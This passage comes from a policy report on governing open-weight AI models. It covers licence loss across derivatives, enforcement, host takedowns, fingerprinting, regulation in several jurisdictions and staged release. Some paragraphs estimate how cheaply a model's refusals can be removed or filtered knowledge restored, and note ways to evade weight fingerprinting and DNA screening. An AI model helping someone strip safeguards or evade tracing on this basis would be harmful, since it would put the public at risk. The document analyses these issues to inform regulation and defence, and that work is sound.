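A licence restriction can be lost in a single step, even if no one means to remove it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose developers checked where their training data came from. One dataset was a Tamil translation of Alpaca, a set of instructions from Stanford University. The translation's page listed a licence that permits commercial use, which Stanford's original licence forbids. The developers released their model under Apache 2.0, with a notice listing the doubtful material so that users could judge it.

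Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of such losses, *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They found about a million links between parent models and derivatives by reading the field where uploaders can name a base model, searching descriptions for phrases such as "fine-tuned from", and using clues in model names (a model whose name ends in "GGUF" is usually a compressed copy).

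They then picked out 1,916 models that had no parent model and whose licences restricted harmful uses. These had 133,812 descendants within ten generations. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 generations. At that rate, 59% of direct derivatives would still show one, as would 35% of the next generation and 20% of the one after.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from the public record which rules apply to a model. This was possible for 38% of models after one step and 9% after seven. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because it is the first generation in which no more than 20% of models pass this test. The exact number shouldn't be taken too seriously. The decline was uneven, with more than half of the models passing in some of the generations from two to four, and a cut-off of 40% would have put the horizon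 at one step.

Most of the failures were blank records. Merging restricted models with unrestricted ones made a smaller difference. Of the resulting models, 6.6% had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents with known terms were restricted.

Licence terms seem to persist better in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues looked at Python packages that depend, directly or through other packages, on one with a strict licence. On a scale where the strictest licence scores 1, the average fell to 0.42 after two steps but then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. A software package lists the packages it needs, each of which keeps its own licence, while a derivative model is a new file whose maker has to write the terms out again. The measures used for software and models differ, so the comparison is better evidence of a difference in pattern than of a difference in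 size.

Licence restrictions also get lost when people build models into applications. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. When the model had an AI-specific licence, the application also had one only 4.2% of the time. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a responsible-use licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence had dropped those terms.

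Jewitt and colleagues call this "license laundering", a term that is too strong for some of these cases. An application's licence may cover only its own code, and StarCoder's terms are still on StarCoder's page. But a user of the application would have to know to look there.

### Could the host fill in the blanks?

Xu and colleagues simulated two ways to fix unclear licences. Under an inheritance rule, Hugging Face would give a model with no clear licence the strictest terms found among its ancestors. Under a declaration rule, every such model would need a definite label, and would count as restricted if no ancestor had clear terms. The table shows the average governance horizon, in steps, by how many of these models the host fixed.

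| Share of unclear models fixed | Inheritance rule | Declaration rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Having models inherit licence terms from their ancestors does little because many families of models have no ancestor with clear terms. A declaration rule works sooner, but partly because any definite label counts as a success in the simulation. Labelling a model "restricted" by default wouldn't show what its original developer wanted or stop someone who ignores labels.

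### Why surviving terms are hard to enforce

A copyright licence gives permission to copy something the developer owns. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that developers probably don't own a copyright in their weights, because copyright protects human authorship and an automated process sets the weights. No court has settled the question.

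A developer without a copyright could still rely on a contract, but a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Hugging Face lets developers make users click to accept the terms before downloading, which helps developers enforce the terms against those users. If one of them uploads a copy elsewhere, the next person to download it hasn't agreed to the terms. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts are also sceptical of terms that users could reach only through a link. In some parts of the United States, judges won't enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright doesn't protect.

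Developers sometimes release a model under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 and add a separate policy forbidding some uses. The policy contradicts the licence, which grants broad rights without conditions on use. It is also unclear which changes to a model create a derivative. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) discusses speech models under a licence that forbids sharing altered versions. Whether converting their weights to a less precise number format would break that rule is uncertain, because the licence was written for creative works and no court has decided which changes count.

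Suing is easier when the two sides have a contract and the product is public. Fastcase, a legal data supplier, sued its customer Alexi for allegedly breaching their agreement by training a commercial AI product on its data. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) quotes the terms, which limited Alexi to an agreed purpose. The developer of an open model usually has no such agreement with the person who misuses it, and no way to find out about the misuse.

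According to Henderson and Lemley, no developer was known by late 2024 to have sought damages or an injunction in court over a breach of its terms of use. No such case against a user of an open model has become widely known since, though developers do send warnings. In 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a project that makes software for removing models' refusals. The project took down its modified Llama models, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

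A doubtful legal claim can work if the other side would rather not fight it. Copyright notices to hosts have a similar effect. Meta (2023) sent one to GitHub in March 2023, apparently over the leaked LLaMA model. Under American law, an uploader who contests such a notice must identify themselves, which many anonymous developers won't want to do.

Henderson and Lemley see good reasons not to strengthen these terms. Companies also use them to stop competitors from training models, and strict enforcement could deter honest researchers. For example, a ban on removing safeguards would cover researchers who remove a model's refusals in order to measure how dangerous it is. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are illegal. Public authorities can already act without relying on a licence. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites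 that used modified open models to make fake sexual images of real people.

### What hosting sites see and remove

A host knows which account uploaded a model, what the model's page says and how many times people have downloaded it. It can also test the model by running it. Once someone downloads the model, the host can't see what they do with it unless they run it on the host's computers.

Hugging Face had no detailed rules when it faced its first big controversy in 2022. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned an EleutherAI model on posts from a notoriously hateful internet forum, then let the new model, GPT-4chan, post there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested adding warnings and switching off the demo on the model's page. The company later blocked access to the model completely.

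The hosting site's 2023 policy covered malicious code, the promotion of weapons development and breaches of a model's licence, among other things. Many of its rules depended on what a model was made for or how people had used it. Such rules suit a model built to produce fake pornography of a celebrity, but not a general-purpose model that doesn't refuse requests, because it also has innocent uses.

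In the best-documented case of a host enforcing an inherited use restriction, Hugging Face removed a model in August 2023 that could imitate the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. It cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which forbade political activities. The company later said that the rights holder had asked for the removal, but it is unclear whether any government was involved. GitHub had apparently refused a Chinese body's 2021 request to remove similar models worldwide.

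The case shows that a licence term can carry over to a modified copy and be enforced for a purpose many people would object to. Some terms are also too vague to apply consistently. The licence for Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi, forbids harming "living beings in any way", which taken literally would rule out advice on killing mosquitoes.

Models tend to reappear after they are removed. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude pictures of women, withdrew it after an outcry. Others rebuilt it and posted it on GitHub, which removed several versions but still hosted copies in late 2023. Users of Civitai, a site for image models, have downloaded their favourites in bulk when they expected mass deletions. Civitai later offered private storage that lets users keep access to a model even after the site deletes it.

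After Meta served it with a legal notice, the Heretic project opened a mirror site in Germany and is working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one company, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. A model that Hugging Face removes might also be on ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba, where Hugging Face's decisions have no effect.

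A host can automatically block exact copies of a model by comparing each uploaded file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the hash of the original. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the block fails if someone compresses the model or fine-tunes it slightly. Removal probably works best on models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because few people will keep such a large file at home in case the original disappears.

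### Tracing a copy that nobody labelled

The simplest way to find a model's parent is to read its page, as Xu and colleagues did. They checked their method against another AI model's reading of a sample. The method found about 94% of the true links, but wrongly assigned a parent to about 31% of models that had none. It also relies on what uploaders disclose, so it can't trace a copy whose uploader hides its origin.

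Fingerprinting can link a modified model to its parent without the uploader's help. Light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the modified model's weights still closely resemble its parent's. If investigators can't get the weights, they can ask both models the same unusual questions and compare the answers. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes using fingerprints to fill in missing records. It then checks each family line for conflicts, such as a model whose licence drops the restrictions in an earlier model's responsible-use licence.

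Someone can defeat a simple comparison of weights by reordering a model's internal parts without changing its answers. Heavy retraining and merging with other models also make a copy's weights harder to match to the original's. Weight comparison does not work on a distilled model, which is trained on the original model's answers and may share none of its weights. Similar answers are weaker evidence of copying, since unrelated models are often trained on the same text.

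A watermark is a pattern that the developer hides in the weights before release, or a secret question that only its model answers in a particular way. Watermarks make an accidental match less likely, but further training can weaken them, and developers can't add them to copies already in circulation. Proving a match may also mean revealing the secret, which lets other people remove the watermark. Xu and colleagues favour using signatures in the weights to carry licence terms along with the model, but say the technology is still at an early stage.

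The strength of a match as evidence depends on how investigators found the suspect model. Suppose a developer hides a mark of 40 binary digits, and a suspect model matches 34 of them. If each digit in an unrelated model is random and equally likely to be 0 or 1, about one unrelated model in 240,000 would match at least that well. The match is therefore strong evidence against a model that investigators already suspected for other reasons. But a search of all 2.1 million repositories in the Hugging Face study would produce about nine such matches by chance. A longer mark would largely solve this problem.

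In court, even a conclusive match would prove only that one model came from another. It wouldn't show who made the changes, whether they had agreed to any terms, or whether the developer owns the weights. Tracing would help most against a company that sells a product built on a model whose licence forbids commercial use, because the defendant is known. In the hospital case, the police would first have to find the attacker's computer. A match could then help the families show which laboratory's model the attacker had used. They would need to show this for a negligence claim, whatever the licence terms.

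### What model cards leave out

Most people who build on a model aren't trying to hide anything, and a better record would help them even if no court ever saw it. Almost every model in Chae and colleagues' sample had a model card, and about three quarters of the cards had some safety information, but much of it was too general to act on. A reader who is warned only that a model "may generate harmful content" can't tell how anyone tested the model, what went wrong, or what kind of prompt made it fail.

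The cards also rarely list, in any standard form, the other models used in training. A developer may have trained a model on another model's answers, or used another model to judge which answers were good. The new model can then pick up the other's faults and refusal patterns, and nobody downstream can tell where they came from. Jewitt and colleagues also note that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the field meant for them.

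Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that records which earlier models a model was built from, how its developer trained it to behave, and the results of its safety tests. A firm that builds a medical version of Kimi into an app for clinics would need to know exactly which version of Kimi was adapted, whether it still refused harmful requests after fine-tuning, and whom to tell if a doctor found a dangerous error. Whoever adapted the model could write most of this down in an afternoon, but somebody would have to test the refusals again.

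## What do regulators require, and of whom?

Laws on advanced AI put nearly all their duties on the company that trained the original model. It usually has to test the model, document it or report problems, and can then publish the weights. These laws would rarely require the firm that adapted Kimi for clinics to test again whether the model refuses harmful requests, though rules on medical products might require other tests. In the hospital case, regulators could have questioned the AI laboratory about its tests. Even if they had found the volunteers who removed the refusals, they could have demanded little of them.

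| Rules | Who has the duties | What triggers them | What happens after a modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers whose models reach the EU market | Being a general-purpose model, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | The modifier takes on a developer's duties after using about a third of the original computing |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Later training counts towards the total, but small changes have no rule of their own |
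| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
| White House testing framework | American developers of closed models, who take part voluntarily | Leading hacking ability | No known rule |
| China's draft export controls | Whoever transfers a listed technology abroad | The technology is on the list | Technology that is already public is outside the controls |

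### Europe's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, provide information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties don't apply to a developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that a licence with special conditions for companies with many users doesn't count as free and open-source, so Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 would not qualify.

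The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable enough to do large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can add other models. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token. At six FLOP per weight per token, its training would have passed the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. DeepSeek had already trained V3 on nearly that many in 2024, so Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold.

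Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model, because developers can't easily monitor an open model after its release.

The Code calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and few existing safeguards do so for long. A strict regulator could therefore conclude that nobody can publish the weights of a truly dangerous model and still comply, while a lenient one might accept a good set of tests and a warning on the download page.

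The duties took effect on August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start enforcing them a year later, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Moonshot could obey by deleting Kimi from Hugging Face, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

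### When a modifier becomes responsible

Someone who changes a model can become its "provider" in law, with a developer's duties. Tse and colleagues explain that this happens when the change significantly affects how general, capable or risky the model is. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier normally becomes a provider after using more than a third as much computing as went into the original model. If nobody can establish the original total for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

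Harmful changes can take far less compute. Suppose a model uses as many weights per token as Kimi K3 and took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An attacker might remove its refusals by training it on 51 examples of 1,000 tokens each, making ten passes through them. Restoring knowledge that the developer had filtered out might take 300 million tokens, as in the attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

| Change | Tokens | Computing (FLOP) | Share of the modifier threshold |
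|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | 510,000 | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | About one ten-millionth |
| Restoring filtered knowledge | 300 million | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | About 1/18,000 |
| Smallest change that reaches the threshold | 5.3 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | All of it |

The second change would take about 130 hours on a single H100 chip, if the chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That much chip time would cost roughly $325 to $520 at the rental prices Air and colleagues give. In practice, the attacker would need several servers for a shorter time, because the model wouldn't fit on one chip.

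Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. Training the model on 300 million tokens of medical notes takes exactly as much computing as restoring its knowledge of pathogens, so a rule that covered one would cover both. The threshold works better for its more ordinary purpose of exempting people who adapt models on a small scale from a large developer's paperwork, while still covering a company that does huge amounts of retraining. Because the threshold is only an indicative criterion, the Commission could perhaps treat a small but dangerous change as significant, but it would still have to find the person who made it.

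### California, New York and a bill that failed

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not exempt open models, but a developer that honestly describes the risks can still publish the weights.

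New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar after amendments, though it gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

Both laws may miss the strongest open models. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. Compute used for reinforcement learning would count too, but it would have to be very large to make up the difference.

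An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have treated modified models very differently. Under its final text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the responsible developer. Otherwise, the original developer would have stayed responsible and would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

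In the hospital case, the laboratory would therefore have had to plan for people like the volunteers. This would have filled the gap the European rule leaves, but a developer can't stop anyone from removing a model's safeguards after its release. If the model was dangerous enough, the only sure way to comply would have been to keep the weights private. People who think such models should stay closed would see that as an advantage, but many in the open-source community saw it as a ban.

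Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law based on a model's size and cost could overlook smaller models that were just as dangerous. An article in Just Security describes an intense backlash against the bill for including open models, and cites it as an example of why the Biden administration's later export controls covered only the weights of closed models.

### Washington tests closed models first

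President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets the government examine certain models during the 30 days before release. On August 4, the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for these examinations. The White House doesn't plan to publish it, so the details come from people who spoke to American reporters. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of those reports by China's state news agency, says the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Submission is voluntary. The framework initially excludes American open-weight models, though it could cover one that achieves a breakthrough in ability.

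If the aim is to prevent misuse, open models need testing before release more than closed ones do, yet they are the ones exempted. Officials who find a problem in a closed model after its release can ask the developer to fix it or switch it off, but with an open model, testing before release is the last chance to prevent the harm. The exemption is easier to defend for today's models. American open models trail the best closed ones by months, so officials with limited time would learn about the most dangerous abilities sooner by testing closed models, though this argument weakens as the gap narrows.

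The framework also doesn't cover Chinese models, which make up most of the strongest open models. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot published it, but they had no power to stop the release.

### China keeps open release, but adds a checkpoint

China's rules for generative AI services, in force since 2023, apply to both open and closed models. They bind whoever offers a service to the public in China, which can be a company that adapted someone else's model. Özcan and colleagues point out that the rules mainly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights, and deal less with the dangers of advanced models.

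On September 14, 2026, a national standards committee published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which addresses those dangers. According to Tse and colleagues, the framework calls on model providers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell people who download a model about its risks and their own responsibilities, and specify forbidden uses. The framework is guidance, so its effect depends on whether developers and hosts choose to follow it.

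China's draft export controls would be binding. On October 16, the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports (商务部, 2026). The public had until November 15 to comment. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there.

China would ban the export of some technologies, including tools that use AI to generate malicious code and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), core technologies of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data. Other technologies, such as AI for finding software flaws, would need an export licence. According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), so would models with more than 2 trillion weights.

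The exceptions are generous. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer session published by state television, a ministry spokesperson said that companies that make AI technology open-source would get automatic licences, in most cases as soon as they applied. Companies would not need a licence for technology that is already public, or to let foreigners use a model through an app or online service. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, although a company that used its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

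Here too, a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, would be above the size threshold. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion, would be far below it, even though Z.AI trained it to hack. The separate restriction on finding software flaws might cover GLM-5.3, depending on how the final list defines that technology. It is also unclear whether the ban on malicious-code tools could apply to a general model that writes such code only after someone removes its refusals.

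For now, the controls don't seem to be stopping releases. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account linked to state television announced on October 22 that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases and foreign licences. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks later.

But a government that registers every release can more easily refuse one later. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, argues that the draft is a sign Beijing could close off its open models, though it isn't doing so yet. In July, the ministry had already discussed stricter options, including a ban on public release, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to a commentary from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. CNAS's introduction to a later article, *A Closing Door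 on Open Weights?*, describes the October draft as a potential shift in China's long support for open models.

Beijing has reasons not to go further. According to an analysis from Jamestown, developers around the world improve the models it allows to be released, which partly offsets American chip restrictions. A writer for Tech Policy Press doubts predictions that China will close its models because dissidents might use them, since the state already checks people's identities and monitors what they post online. Hacking seems more likely to make China close them. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes growing official concern about hacking, and the draft mentions it twice.

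### Could a government enforce a ban?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on whom the ban applies to.

A government could probably stop companies in its own country from publishing new weights, because few companies can train a leading model and those that can have offices, bank accounts and executives. Such a ban would do little if other countries allowed publication. If the United States banned open releases, attackers could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, and American defenders would lose the domestic alternatives.

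A ban on downloading or using foreign models would be harder to enforce. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, for example, would have banned importing AI models, including open ones, from China or exporting them there. Hosting sites and large companies would obey such a law, but a criminal could keep using a saved copy or find one on a foreign site. The burden would fall mostly on lawful users, such as the Hugging Face staff who used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in.

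### Release licences and free speech

A government could instead require a licence for each release, and refuse it only for models that failed a safety review. The decision would then come before release, while the developer still has full control. Reviewers would need to test the model with its safeguards removed. They would also need a standard for refusing a licence, and neither the marginal-risk approach nor a fixed threshold provides one that everyone accepts.

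In the United States, a licensing scheme for model weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any such scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway.

The case for treating weights as speech draws on the encryption disputes of the 1990s. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the government's licensing of encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The judges stressed that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case and never issued a new one on the question. The best argument against treating weights as speech is that nobody reads billions of weights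 the way programmers read source code. Still, researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on their work.

If courts applied the rules on prior restraint, a licensing office would have to decide quickly. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the censor must go to court to justify a refusal, and the court must rule promptly. Deciding quickly would be difficult because thoroughly testing a model's most dangerous abilities takes weeks. But a scheme that covered only a few very capable models, set out its criteria in advance and allowed quick appeals would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that gave officials broad discretion.

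### Export controls work while someone holds the switch

Export controls can work quickly on a closed model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam recounts that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. By July 9 the government had removed the controls, according to FDD.

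The same order would have achieved far less against an open model. Its developer could have stopped offering downloads, but it couldn't have stopped the people already running the model. American export rules also generally don't apply to published technology, and China's draft has a similar exception. These exceptions make sense, since officials can't control the export of something already on the internet. But they let a company escape the controls on its model by publishing it, unless publishing needs a licence too. China's draft does require one for restricted models, at least formally.

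### Checks on computing and on DNA

Governments can also leave the weights unregulated and control something else that an attacker needs. For example, they could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious use. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024. CNAS notes that the department issued a different rule in November 2026, on Chinese companies' remote access to computing.

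These checks are enforceable because cloud companies are few and keep records. They would work best on models like Kimi K3, which hardly anyone can run at home, and not at all on a small model that fits on a gaming card. Cloud companies would also struggle to recognize an attacker by the size of the order. A harmful fine-tuning run that costs a few hundred dollars looks like thousands of legitimate ones. Checks could still help the police find out who rented the machines afterwards, which would have made the hospital attacker easier to trace. (Whether splitting up a large training run could defeat them is part of the problem of decentralized training.)

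DNA screening applies at a later stage of an attacker's plan. Most large companies that make DNA to order compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works whichever AI model the attacker used, whether or not anyone could have traced the model, and it would also help if the attacker had used no AI.

However, an attacker who knows which companies screen their orders will order from one that doesn't. Even if companies with 90% of the market screen voluntarily, they will therefore prevent much less than 90% of attempts. An attacker could also split a sequence into short pieces and order them from different companies, or buy a machine that makes DNA. AI may help attackers evade screening too. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI-redesigned versions of toxins had gotten past screening software. After its makers improved it, the software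 still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work.

A legal requirement that covered every company, including the makers of DNA machines, would fix the most obvious of these gaps. It looks easier to enforce than any rule about what people do with downloaded weights, because these companies are few, have physical premises and need a good reputation to sell to laboratories. But it would protect only against biological attacks that need made-to-order DNA. Hacking has no equivalent supplier to regulate, because an attacker who has the weights can get everything else online.

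### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can also slow down voluntarily. Tse and colleagues propose sorting each model into one of three zones before release:

- In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm. The developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further precautions. The developer might release the model gradually, give it to approved researchers, or offer it as a service while deciding about the weights.
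- In the red zone, the model has crossed a line such as giving serious help with a biological weapon. The developer suspends the release.

How much testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far behind needs only a simpler review. The yellow zone is hardest for open models because most of its precautions stop working once the weights are public. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer can't move it back, so other people have to strengthen their defences.

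Z.AI, which helped write the framework, partly followed it when it withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Its security partners examined the model first, then Z.AI gave more people access through its own service, and finally it published the weights. Two weeks is enough time to find and fix some serious flaws, but not for everyone to install the fixes.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes a longer sequence of steps for releasing a model. A developer would first give a few people access to the model as a service, then open the service to everyone. Next, or at the same time, it would let vetted users fine-tune the model on the developer's own machines and give vetted safety researchers access to the weights. It might publish the weights only after that. At each step it would choose the most open option that the evidence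 supported, and it might never publish the weights.

Fine-tuning on the developer's machines is the most interesting of these stages. Users can adapt the model with their own data, which is much of what they want from open weights, while the developer can still watch for misuse and cut people off. This is riskier than only letting users query the model, because someone could train it to do harm before the developer noticed. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it benefits if other developers adopt the idea, though it also publishes weights of its own.

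Before releasing two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organizations early access. They looked for ordinary misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons or hacking, and signs of scheming or sabotage. The company also retrained both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them again on weapons and hacking. The retrained versions were about as capable as existing open models, so the company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

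This is more than most developers of open models do, and the retraining addresses the most obvious weakness of ordinary tests. But the retraining was meant to remove refusals. OpenAI tested a stronger attack on gpt-oss by training it in new dangerous skills. The conclusion also depends on comparing Inkling with models already available, a baseline that rises with every release. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it will have to change its approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

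The company leaves the hardest questions for a later, more detailed framework: what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what would make it pause, and how to measure whether society is ready. Without answers, outsiders can't tell whether a developer followed its own plan. Özcan and colleagues want these decisions to follow common tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In future, some weights would be available only to verified users for approved purposes. That restriction would need strong security as well as good vetting, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed.

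A common standard would also have to bind developers who don't want it. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A careful developer that delays releasing its weights by six months gives defenders that extra time only if nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.
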